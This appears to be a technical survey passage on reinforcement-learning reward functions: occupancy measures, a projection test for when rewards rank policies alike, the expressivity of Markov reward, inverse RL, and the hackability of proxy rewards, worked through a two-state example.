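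Skalse and Abate argue differently. They first characterise when two rewards give each policy the same return. They do this by showing that the changes to a reward vector that leave every return unchanged form the same space, of dimension |S|−1, as the shaping rewards whose potential averages to zero over the starting states. Their dimension count requires the exact dimension of Ω, which they get from invariance of domain, a theorem of topology. The argument here uses the short step inside Ω instead of that theorem.

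Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem is easy to misapply to state-action rewards. Shaping with a potential that varies between states usually makes the reward depend on the next state, so shaping alone keeps rewards in this class only if the potential is constant. Redistribution alone allows no change. Someone who considered the two separately would conclude that only constants can be added. Together, however, they allow any potential, because redistribution can replace the shaped reward with its average over next states, which depends only on the state and action.

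Most dimensions of a reward function have no effect on how it ranks policies. In the *STARC* experiments, with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries. Averaging over next states reduces these to 128, and projection leaves a space of 96 dimensions. In the two-state example, the corresponding numbers are 8, 4 and 2. Only the direction of a non-zero projected reward matters, so a single angle on the plane of the kite describes the ranking of policies.

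### Carrying out the test

To project a reward vector R, look for the weights φ that make R − Aᵀφ perpendicular to every row of A. This requires A(R − Aᵀφ) = 0, or AAᵀφ = AR. The matrix AAᵀ is invertible because the rows of A are linearly independent, so φ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹AR, and the projected reward is

r = [ I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A ] R.

The whole test then runs as follows.

1. Delete any states that the agent cannot reach, and average each reward over the next state.
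2. Build A from the transition probabilities and the discount factor.
3. For each reward, solve AAᵀφ = AR and compute r = R − Aᵀφ.
4. If both projected rewards are zero, the rewards are equivalent. If only one is zero, they are not.
5. Otherwise divide each projected reward by its length. The rewards are equivalent exactly when the two results are the same.

In the two-state example,

AAᵀ = (1.5, −1; −1, 1.5) and (AAᵀ)⁻¹ = (1.2, 0.8; 0.8, 1.2),

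with a semicolon between the rows. For the true reward R0 = (0,1,0,0), AR0 = (1, −0.5), which gives φ = (0.8, 0.2) and Aᵀφ = (0.4, 0.7, 0.1, −0.2). The projected reward is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2).

Now shape R0 with the potential Φ = (0, 2). The added reward is 0 for 1S, 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 for 1M, 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 for 2S and 0 − 2 = −2 for 2M, so the shaped reward is (0, 2, −1, −2). It looks quite unlike R0. It penalises everything the agent can do in state 2, and the angle between the two vectors is 48.2 degrees. For the shaped reward, AR = (3, −3.5) and φ = (0.8, −1.8), and subtracting Aᵀφ = (0.4, 1.7, −0.9, −2.2) again leaves (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). The projected angle is 0, so the two rewards are equivalent. The returns confirm it:

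| Policy | R0 | Shaped reward | Projected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| MM | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SM | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| MS | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Shaping lowers every return by 1, the average of Φ over the two starting states.

The proxy (1,1,0,0) fails the test. Its projected reward is (0.3, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1), which is not a positive multiple of (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) because the first entries have opposite signs.

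When two rewards pass the test, the calculation also gives the transformation between them. If r₂ = c r₁, then R₂ is c R₁ shaped with the potential cφ₁ − φ₂. In the example, c = 1, and φ₁ − φ₂ = (0.8, 0.2) − (0.8, −1.8) recovers the potential (0, 2). One can check the result by hand by adding the shaping reward to R₁ and comparing the sum with R₂.

Projecting a reward requires solving only |S| equations in |S| unknowns, without writing out the projection matrix and its (|S||A|)² entries. Even so, Karwowski and colleagues consider the formula to require too much computation for environments with many states. They describe, but did not implement, an alternative that trains two potential functions against each other until the shaped reward is perpendicular to every possible shaping reward. When the transition probabilities are known, fitting one potential by least squares is enough, because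 the projected reward is the shortest vector that shaping can produce from R.

### Projecting onto the wrong space

In the main text of their paper, Karwowski and colleagues define a projection onto the linear span of Ω. This projection keeps one dimension too many, which invalidates the test.

Projecting onto the span removes only the rewards under which every policy has return 0. In the two-state example, these are the multiples of (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5), the shaping reward for Φ = (−1, 1). Removing this component turns R0 into (−0.15, 0.55, 0.15, 0.45) and R0 + 1 = (1, 2, 1, 1) into (0.85, 1.55, 1.15, 1.45). The angle between the results is about 35 degrees, although R0 and R0 + 1 rank all policies identically. R0 − 1 = (−1, 0, −1, −1), which penalises every action except the one that R0 rewards, is about 112 degrees from R0 after projection, so two equivalent rewards appear to conflict.

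The paper's appendix gives the correct formula, I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, and the correct dimension, |S|(|A|−1), but calls the space the span of Ω. A proposition in the paper states that the projected angle is 0 if and only if two rewards give the same ordering of policies. Apart from trivial rewards, this is true with the appendix formula but false with a projection onto the span, so the mistake seems to be in the wording.

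It does affect one equation. The main text states that the return equals η · r, with r the projected reward. That is correct for the span, but for D the return is

J(π) = η · r + μ · φ,

since η · Aᵀφ = (Aη) · φ = μ · φ. The last term is the same for every policy. For R0 it is 0.5, the gap between the first and last columns of the table above. A formula that contains only differences in return is unaffected, whereas a formula that uses the return of a single policy needs the constant put back.

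A programmer can make the same mistake without reading the paper, for example by estimating the occupancy measures of many policies and projecting the reward onto the space they span. Subtracting one measure from all the others before projecting gives vectors in D.

### Rewards that project to zero

A projected reward is zero exactly when the reward vector is the expected value of a shaping reward. The reward is then trivial, meaning that every policy has the same return. In the example, (0, 1, −1, −2) is the shaping reward for Φ = (0, 2). Its entries vary and its length is about 2.4, but every policy has return −1.

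All trivial rewards are equivalent to one another and to no other reward. They need a separate step in the test because they project to the zero vector, whose angle to any other vector is undefined. In a footnote to the *STARC* paper, Skalse and colleagues mention the convention that the angle is 0 degrees if both projected rewards are zero and 90 degrees if only one is. On a computer, rounding errors will usually turn a zero projection into a tiny vector with a meaningless direction, and rescaling it to length 1 would make it look like a nontrivial reward. A program should therefore treat a projected reward as zero when its length is a negligible fraction of the original vector's length.

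### Changes in the environment

Ng, Harada and Russell asked which changes to a reward keep the same policies optimal in every environment and, according to Skalse and colleagues, showed that potential shaping does. The equivalence theorem concerns the ranking of all policies in one fixed environment. Matching the whole ranking is a stricter requirement than matching only the best policies, since rewards with quite different rankings can share an optimal policy. Fixing the environment loosens the condition, which is why the theorem allows redistribution as well as potential shaping.

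Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the action with the 0.9 chance of success begins to fail half the time. The original reward for that action now averages −1.5, and the redistributed one averages 2.5. The rewards were interchangeable before the change, but now the original penalises the action and the redistributed one encourages it.

Potential shaping still preserves the ranking of policies after the transition probabilities change if the reward depends on the next state, because the shaping terms cancel along every possible run. It may not do so if the shaped reward was already averaged over next states using the old probabilities. In the two-state example, if action M stops working in state 2 and leaves the agent there, the policies MM and MS tie for best under R0, with return 0.5. Under the stored vector (0, 2, −1, −2), MS has return −0.5 and is the best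 of the four deterministic policies, while MM has return −2 and ties for the worst. The entry −2 for 2M was calculated for a move to state 1. Recalculating it for staying in state 2 gives −1, and the rankings agree again.

A change of discount factor breaks even the next-state form of shaping. If the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent discounts with γ₂, the terms no longer cancel, and each policy's return changes by

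−Σ μ(s)Φ(s) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σₜ γ₂ᵗ E[Φ(sₜ₊₁)].

The second part depends on where the policy takes the agent. In the two-state example, suppose the reward is still (0, 2, −1, −2), which was built with a discount factor of 0.5, but the agent discounts with 0.9. The returns of SS, MM, SM and MS are then −5, 0, −1 and −8.5, compared with 0, 5, 0 and 0.5 under R0. MS drops from second place to last because it keeps the agent in state 2, where the potential is high. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the leftover term can outweigh any reward. Skalse and Abate use this to prove that a mismatch in the discount factor can change which policies are optimal in any environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes.

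Equivalent rewards remain equivalent when the starting distribution changes, because A does not depend on it. Only the constant μ · Φ changes. If some states become unreachable, more pairs of rewards may become equivalent, since the "only if" half of the test requires every state to be reachable.

Two rewards can order policies identically under all transition probabilities even if they differ by more than shaping and positive scaling. Skalse and Abate give an example with two states. One reward is 1 when a certain action in state 1 leads back to state 1 and 0.5 when it leads to state 2, and the other has these values swapped. All other transitions earn 0 under both. Whatever the transition probabilities are, each reward averages to a positive multiple of the vector that counts uses of that action, so the rankings always agree. But the ratio between the multiples depends on the transition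 probabilities, so no single scaling factor and potential turn one reward into the other.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, a problem known as partial identifiability, so it is important to check whether those functions differ in ways that matter.

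When an agent follows either of two common models of behaviour, a learner with unlimited data and the right model will infer a reward that orders policies correctly. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. A maximal-causal-entropy agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a result by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, who proved in 2022 that shaping and redistribution are the only transformations of the reward that leave both kinds of policy unchanged. By the equivalence theorem, these transformations also preserve the policy ordering.

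The Boltzmann case takes only a few lines to check. The action probabilities in a state determine βQ(s,a) up to a constant shared by all actions there. If two rewards lead to the same policy with the same β, then Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s) for some function Φ. The expected reward of a state-action pair is

Q(s,a) − γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′),

and substituting Q₂ for Q₁ adds γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the expected value of a shaping reward. In the two-state example, R0 gives Q-values of 2/3 and 4/3 for staying and moving in state 1, and 1/3 and 2/3 in state 2. The shaped reward (0, 2, −1, −2) lowers both values in state 2 by 2 and leaves state 1 alone, so the demonstrator acts the same way under either reward.

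Real demonstrators do not follow these models exactly. If the learner assumes the wrong β, it recovers the reward multiplied by a positive constant, which leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that no other kind of error about a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is certain to preserve the ordering. If the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor, it is not guaranteed to find even the right optimal policies. They found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. However, their results require exact agreement, and they expect that a small error in the transition probabilities or discount factor would usually leave the ordering similar.

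The dependence on the environment can also help the learner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that demonstrations from several environments narrow down the reward. Each environment has its own matrix A, and demonstrations in it determine a state-action reward up to a vector in the row space of A. Demonstrations from two environments determine the reward up to a vector that lies in both row spaces. Constant vectors lie in every such row space, because each column of A sums to 1−γ in every environment, so no amount of such data can reveal whether the demonstrator's reward has a constant added to it.

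## Finding the optimal policies for a reward, and the rankings no reward can give

Two rewards rank all policies alike only if their projected rewards point in the same direction. But the best policy usually stays the same when the projected reward turns a little, and changes only when the direction crosses certain boundaries. The shape of Ω determines these boundaries and limits which rankings a reward can produce.

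### The optimal policies form a face

Let m be the highest return any policy achieves under a reward R. The optimal occupancy measures are the points of Ω with η · R = m. If one of them is a weighted average of other points of Ω, with positive weights, then those points also have return m, because none can exceed m and a lower one would bring the average below m. The set of points where a linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope is called a face, so the optimal occupancy measures form a face of Ω. The faces of the kite are its four corners, its four sides and the kite itself, which is the optimal set for a trivial reward.

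The Bellman equation shows which policies share a face. Let V(s) be the largest of the Q-values Q(s,a) in state s, and let g(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a) be the shortfall, the return lost by taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards. Since R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′), we have R = AᵀV − g, and therefore

J(π) = μ · V − η · g.

The first term is the best possible return, and each discounted visit to a pair lowers the policy's return by that pair's shortfall. Under R0, V = (4/3, 2/3) and g = (2/3, 0, 1/3, 0). MS makes 1.5 discounted visits to 2S, where the shortfall is 1/3, so its return is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

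A policy is optimal exactly when it never visits a pair with a positive shortfall. Suppose the agent can start in any state, so every policy visits every state. An optimal policy can then choose freely among the zero-shortfall actions in each state. Each face of Ω corresponds to a non-empty set of allowed actions in each state, and a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly that face optimal. Ω therefore has (2^|A| − 1)^|S| faces, or 3² = 9 for the kite.

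### The rewards that make a policy optimal

A policy with occupancy measure η is optimal under R when (η − η′) · R ≥ 0 for every η′ in Ω. Adding two rewards that satisfy these inequalities, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another reward that satisfies them. The rewards that make the policy optimal therefore form a convex cone, called the normal cone of Ω at η.

The equation R = AᵀV − g shows that every reward in the cone is the sum of a vector that potential shaping can produce and penalties, possibly zero, on pairs that the policy never visits. Conversely, any such sum makes the policy optimal, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and this policy avoids all the penalties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove a general version that also covers safety constraints and bonuses for randomness in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained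 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Projection removes the shaping part, so the penalties alone generate the cone in D. In the two-state example, a projected reward is an arrow in the plane of the kite, and replacing η with R in the formulas for the kite's coordinates gives the arrow's coordinates. MM never stays, so its cone lies between the projections of the penalties for staying, (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0), which point 53.3° above and 53.3° below the horizontal axis. The other cones can be found in the same way. Their angles are measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis.

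| Policy | Pairs it never visits | Directions that make it optimal | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 1S, 2S | −53.3° to 53.3° | 106.6° |
| MS | 1S, 2M | 53.3° to 155.9° | 102.6° |
| SS | 1M, 2M | 155.9° to 204.1° | 48.2° |
| SM | 1M, 2S | 204.1° to 306.7° | 102.6° |

For a reward on the boundary between two cones, both cones' policies are optimal, and so is every point on the side of the kite that joins them. The cones of all the faces make up the normal fan, which divides reward space according to which policies are optimal. Sharper corners have wider cones, so SS, the bluntest corner of the kite, is optimal for the fewest reward directions.

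Rewards in the same cone can still order the remaining policies differently. The projected reward of (0,1,1,0) points at 90° and that of (0,2,1,0) at 65.9°, so both select MS:

| Policy | Return under (0,1,1,0) | Return under (0,2,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| MS | 2 | 2.5 |
| MM | 1 | 2 |
| SS | 1 | 1 |
| SM | 0 | 0 |

SS and MM tie under the first reward, but MM earns twice as much as SS under the second. This difference matters for an agent that stops training early, but not for one that is certain to find MS.

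### The cost of crossing a boundary

*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* uses the normal fan to study rewards that change from one episode to the next while the transition probabilities stay fixed. It defines the face-crossing price as the smallest regret an agent can have under the new reward if it keeps to a policy that was optimal under the old one. A change from R0 to 100 · R0 has length 99 and price 0. A change from R0 to (0,1,1,0) has length 1 and price 1, because MM earns 1 under the new reward and MS earns 2.

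We can compute the return lost by keeping the old policy without listing the whole fan, which has far too many cones in most environments. We find the shortfalls under the new reward and add them up, weighting each by the old policy's discounted visits. For (0,1,1,0) the shortfalls are (1, 0, 0, 1), and MM makes one discounted visit to 2M, so the loss is again 1. If each reward has a single optimal policy, the loss is at most the length of the change in reward times the distance between the two corners. Keeping the old policy therefore loses little return when a small change in reward crosses a boundary.

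In the paper's simulations, the regret of a learner that always played the previous optimum had a correlation of 1.00 with the price and 0.89 with the total change in reward. The correlation of 1.00 confirms a theorem about that learner rather than a general pattern. Both correlations fell to about 0.46 in the pooled results of all four algorithms.

### What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward

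An observer who sees an agent behave optimally learns only that the reward lies in the normal cone of its policy. If the agent follows MM in the two-state example, the cone is the set of rewards with

3 R(1S) ≤ 2 R(1M) + R(2M) and 3 R(2S) ≤ R(1M) + 2 R(2M).

Each action the agent could have taken but didn't gives one inequality, making |S|(|A|−1) in all. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses such linear constraints to describe the rewards that fit an observed policy. Watching MM for longer adds no inequalities. R0 and (0,0,0,1) both satisfy the two inequalities for MM, although MS is better than SM under R0 and worse under (0,0,0,1). The zero reward also fits MM, as it fits any behaviour.

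A maximal-causal-entropy demonstrator reveals more. It takes every action with positive probability, so there are no unvisited pairs to penalise. If the observer knows the size of the demonstrator's bonus for randomness, only shaping remains undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a safety constraint can remove this advantage. Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. An unconstrained demonstrator takes the second action with probability 0.88. If the constraint caps that probability at 0.75, the demonstrator stays at the cap for any difference in reward of about 1.1 or more, so the observer can't tell that the true difference is 2.

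The demonstrator does not have to be optimal either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from the feasible reward set, which is the normal cone restricted to rewards with non-negative entries that sum to 1. If a demonstrator's return is at most ε below the optimum, they relax each inequality by ε. They then keep only the rewards that fit every demonstrator. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward to all the data, this gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550.

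If every ε is positive, the relaxed feasible set contains a reward for every policy ordering that a reward can give. Averaging any reward with a constant reward preserves the policy ordering but shrinks all differences in return, and with enough weight on the constant, every shortfall drops below ε. The choice of a reward within the set therefore matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, which steers them away from nearly constant rewards. They also acknowledge that the values of ε may be unknown in practice.

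### Rankings that no reward can give

The point where the kite's diagonals cross is both an equal mixture of SM and MS and a 3:1 mixture of SS and MM, so every reward satisfies

½ J(SM) + ½ J(MS) = ¾ J(SS) + ¼ J(MM).

If SS and MM both ranked above SM and MS, the right side would be larger than the left, and if both ranked below them, it would be smaller. The equality therefore rules out 8 of the 24 strict orderings of the four policies.

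The unequal weights rule out four more rankings. Suppose the order were SM, MM, MS, SS from best to worst. The left side would exceed the plain average of J(MM) and J(SS). That average would exceed the right side, which gives more weight to SS, the worse of the two. For the same reason, SS can be the worst policy only if MM is the best, and the best only if MM is the worst.

The remaining 12 orderings all occur. Two policies tie when the projected reward is perpendicular to the line between their corners. The six pairs of policies give 12 such directions, all different, which cut the circle into 12 arcs with one strict ordering each. Four of the arcs lie in MM's cone, three in MS's, three in SM's, and two in SS's.

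A designer might well want one of the rankings that no reward vector can express. SM brings the agent to state 1 wherever it starts, and MS brings it to state 2. A designer who wants to know where to find the agent, but doesn't mind which state it is in, would rank both above SS and MM.

### The expressivity of Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine this kind of failure systematically. Their target is the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, action and next state. They consider three kinds of task:

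- A set of acceptable policies is a non-empty set of deterministic policies. Under the "equal" criterion, the reward must make all of them optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. Under the "range" criterion, each acceptable policy need only beat each unacceptable one.
- A policy order is a partial ordering of the deterministic policies.
- A trajectory order is a partial ordering of sequences of N state-action pairs.

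Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample resembles the logical function XOR, because the agent must choose the first action in exactly one of two states, which makes SM and MS the acceptable policies. They argue that whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other, so a reward that makes SM and MS optimal also makes SS and MM optimal. Changing the transition probabilities or discount factor doesn't make the task expressible.

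Under the equal criterion, a set of deterministic policies is expressible exactly when it contains all the deterministic policies on some face. The kite has 9 faces, so 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of its four policies are expressible. The other six are the two diagonals and the four sets of three policies. The range criterion allows the sets of three, since for each policy some reward ranks it strictly below the other three, but it still excludes the diagonals.

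Some rankings of trajectories are also impossible for any reward to give. Call the states s and t and the actions a and b, and suppose that the sequences (sa, tb) and (sb, ta) must each have a higher return than (sa, ta) and (sb, tb). Taken together, the first two sequences contain the same rewards at the same steps as the last two. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the first two sequences can't both have higher returns than the last two.

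A second counterexample seems less damaging. It requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. On that reading, neither policy can be preferred to the other, because both produce the same distribution of outcomes.

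Linear programming can decide whether a task is expressible, because returns are linear in the unknown reward and every required comparison is therefore a linear inequality. The program searches for the reward that satisfies these inequalities with the largest margin. For a set of acceptable policies, it only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. It runs in polynomial time in the size of the task description. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only finitely many values. A task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

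To measure how often no reward can express a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The faces of Ω may help explain this. If every policy visits every state, two policies are joined by an edge of Ω only when they differ in one state. With four states and three actions, such an environment has 7⁴ = 2,401 faces, but its 81 deterministic policies form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets. These numbers are for arbitrary sets, however, and the tasks people care about may be more orderly.

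### Adding constraints or memory

Several rewards can sometimes separate good policies from bad ones when a single reward can't. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) counts a policy as acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a given lower bound. A single reward can separate the good policies from the bad exactly when the convex hulls of their occupancy measures don't intersect. With several rewards, it is enough that no bad policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the good ones. This always holds for deterministic policies with different occupancy measures, because each of these measures is a corner of Ω.

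In the two-state example, the discounted number of moves is 0 for SS, 0.5 for SM and MS, and 2 for MM. Requiring between 0.25 and 1 moves accepts SM and MS and rejects the other two. But the accepted region is convex, so it also contains the point where the diagonals cross. An agent that picks SS three times out of four and MM otherwise is at that point, so it would pass. Miura connects the XOR task to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third. If only visit counts matter, the designer in the example violates this axiom by preferring SM and MS to SS and MM.

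Another way out is to let the reward depend on the past. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a policy ordering that a reward machine, which adds a finite memory to the reward, can induce but no Markov reward can. In the two-state example, suppose a move at the first step earns 1 and every later move earns −2. SM and MS then earn 0.5, SS earns 0 and MM earns 1 − 2 = −1, as the designer wanted. But an agent with memory can earn 1 by moving at the first step and then staying, whichever state it starts in. Its final state then depends on where it started, which defeats the purpose. Mixing SM and MS equally gives the same distribution of runs as mixing SS and this new policy equally, so the XOR problem reappears in a larger set of policies.

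### Objectives that are not linear in the visit counts

An objective can also be a non-linear function of the occupancy measure η. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) studies concave functions of η. One example is the entropy of state visits, which is higher when an agent explores more evenly. If p(s) = (1−γ) Σₐ η(s,a) is the share of visits to state s, the entropy is −Σ p(s) log p(s). SS and MM divide their visits equally and have entropy 0.693. SM and MS make three quarters of their visits to one state and have entropy 0.562. Entropy therefore ranks SS and MM above SM and MS, which no reward can do.

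Reversing the sign of entropy ranks SM and MS highest, as the designer wanted. But negative entropy is convex and has a separate peak at each of these corners. If the designer slightly prefers one state to the other, one peak is lower, and an agent that improves its policy in small steps may end up there. Concave objectives avoid this problem on Ω, but they can't rank SM and MS strictly above all of their mixtures.

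Even for a concave objective, the Bellman equation no longer holds, because the usefulness of visiting a state depends on how often the agent visits it overall. Value functions and the methods that rely on them, such as Q-learning, are therefore lost too. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* explains that the gradient of the objective still acts as a reward near the current policy, but changes as the policy changes. For an agent that follows MS, the gradient of the entropy is higher at state 1, which the agent rarely visits. If the agent treated this gradient as a fixed reward and optimised it fully, it would switch to SM. The gradient would then be higher at state 2, and the agent would switch back to MS, so it would never learn to divide its time equally.

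Small steps can avoid the oscillation. Zhang and colleagues prove that their gradient method converges to the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, even though the objective is not concave in the action probabilities. The proof relies on the objective being concave in the occupancy measure η, and it requires a well-behaved one-to-one map between policy parameters and occupancy measures. A table of action probabilities meets this requirement when the agent can start in any state, but a general softmax policy, such as one computed by a neural network, may not.

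## Measuring disagreement by the projected angle

The equivalence test only answers yes or no, and most proxies fail it. The projected rewards also show how badly a proxy fails. The projected angle θ between two non-trivial rewards R₁ and R₂ is the angle between their projected rewards r₁ and r₂, so

cos θ = (r₁ · r₂) / (|r₁| |r₂|).

Karwowski and colleagues use this angle to measure how far a proxy is from the true reward. It runs from 0°, where the two rewards order policies identically, to 180°, where the orderings are opposite. In the two-state example, R0 projects to (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and the proxy (0,4,1,0) projects to (−1.8, 1.1, 0.3, 0.4). Their dot product is 1.1 and their lengths are √0.3 and √4.7, so cos θ = 0.926 and θ = 22.1°. The proxy (0,1,1,0) projects to (−0.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2), which is 65.9° from R0's projection.

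### How often two rewards disagree

Changing the policy moves the occupancy measure by some vector d in D and changes the two returns by d · r₁ and d · r₂. The rewards disagree about the change when these numbers have opposite signs.

Suppose d points in a uniformly random direction in D. Only the part of d in the plane of r₁ and r₂ affects the two dot products, and by symmetry the direction of that part is uniformly random within the plane. The line perpendicular to r₁ separates the directions that raise the return under R₁ from those that lower it, and the line perpendicular to r₂ does the same for R₂. The rewards disagree in two opposite wedges between these lines, each of width θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the circle's 2π radians, so the probability of disagreement is θ/π. A random change that raises the proxy return has the same probability, θ/π, of lowering the true return.

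| Proxy | Angle from R0 | Random directions with disagreement | Pairs of deterministic policies reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,4,1,0) | 22.1° | 12% | 0 of 6 |
| (0,2,1,0) | 41.8° | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 65.9° | 37% | 1 of 6 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 114.1° | 63% | 3 of 6 |

The last two columns differ because the directions between actual pairs of policies are not uniformly random. Only six lines join the corners of the kite, and two rewards disagree about a pair of corners only when the line joining them falls in the wedges. The rewards (0, 3.1, 1, 0) and (0, 2.9, 1, 0) are 1.8° apart and disagree on 1% of random directions, including the direction from MM to MS. MM is the best policy under the first reward, and MS is the best under the second.

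Training does not change the policy in random directions. A step straight along the proxy's projected reward raises the true return whenever θ is below 90°, but once the agent reaches the boundary of Ω it has to turn, and the new direction may lie in a wedge where the two rewards disagree. So θ/π helps interpret the angle, but it should not be used to predict how often optimising a proxy will lower the true return.

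### Some pair of policies is always reversed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward and a strict preference under the other does not count as a reversal. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and a trivial reward is unhackable with any other. The theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set contains all policies.

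The proof of the equivalence test shows that, starting from a policy that gives every action a positive probability, a short step inside Ω can raise one return and lower the other.

The argument needs only a small ball of occupancy measures, so it also applies to many restricted sets of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that two such restrictions create no new unhackable pairs. The first, meant to exclude bad policies, keeps only those whose proxy return is within ε of the maximum. Some interior points of Ω near the best corner have a return above that threshold, and so do all the points in a small ball around each of them. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which take some action in each state with probability at least δ, for a δ below 1. A policy that takes one action in each state almost always, and each of the others occasionally, is the centre of a small ball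 in that set.

The restriction can still make the reversals much smaller. The highest return under (0,4,1,0) is 4, at MM. Among policies with a proxy return of at least 3.9, no reversal lowers true return by more than 0.075, compared with 0.375 among all policies. There is no distinction between these two cases in the definition of hackability.

The theorem implies that some policy does better at a narrow task and worse overall, unless the reward for that task is equivalent to the full reward. Designers therefore can't be sure that a narrow reward is harmless just because it leaves out everything else they care about, though they often hope so. Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions,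 since a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

### Finite sets of policies

When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can order the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any preference between two of them. Turning the true reward gradually towards its opposite, and stopping when the first strict preference becomes a tie, produces such a proxy.

In the two-state example, R0 points at 24.1° in the plane of the kite and ranks MM above MS, with SS and SM tied for last. Any reward that points between 0° and 53.3° is unhackable with R0 on the four deterministic policies. The range ends at 0° because SM ties with MS there, and at 53.3° because MS ties with MM. The proxy (0,4,1,0) points at 46.2°, which is inside the range, so it reverses none of the six pairs of policies.

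A simplification is a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties and changes nothing else. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value between rooms also depends on how large the differences are. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

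These successes depend on the robot having only eight options. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom assigns 0.5 to this option and 0 to cleaning the kitchen, while their true values are 0.5 and 1.

The paper also studies the two-state environment, with the actions named after their destinations. A computer search found that in each of the 12 possible strict orderings of the deterministic policies, exactly two of the six pairs can be made to tie without making every policy tie. This is because each ordering occupies an arc of directions, and one pair ties at each end of the arc. Three policies can never tie unless the fourth does too, because no three corners of the kite lie on a line. The paper's example of a simplification is the reward (0,3,1,2) in the notation used here. Its returns are 1 + 4J, where J is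 the return under R0, so it is equivalent to R0. On the deterministic policies, R0 is therefore a simplification of its proxy (0,4,1,0), which differs only in ranking SS above SM.

Two of the paper's results for finite policy sets need a small correction. According to the first, a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy exists whenever at least two policies in the set have different occupancy measures. This fails for a set of exactly two such policies with different true returns, since any non-trivial proxy must either order them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The second result tests whether a non-trivial simplification exists by counting the dimensions spanned by the differences between occupancy measures of policies that tie under the reward. According to the paper, a simplification exists exactly when this count is at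 least two below the number of linearly independent occupancy measures. For R0 the counts are 1 and 3, so the test predicts a simplification, but none exists because any reward that keeps the tie between SS and SM must point along R0 or directly against it.

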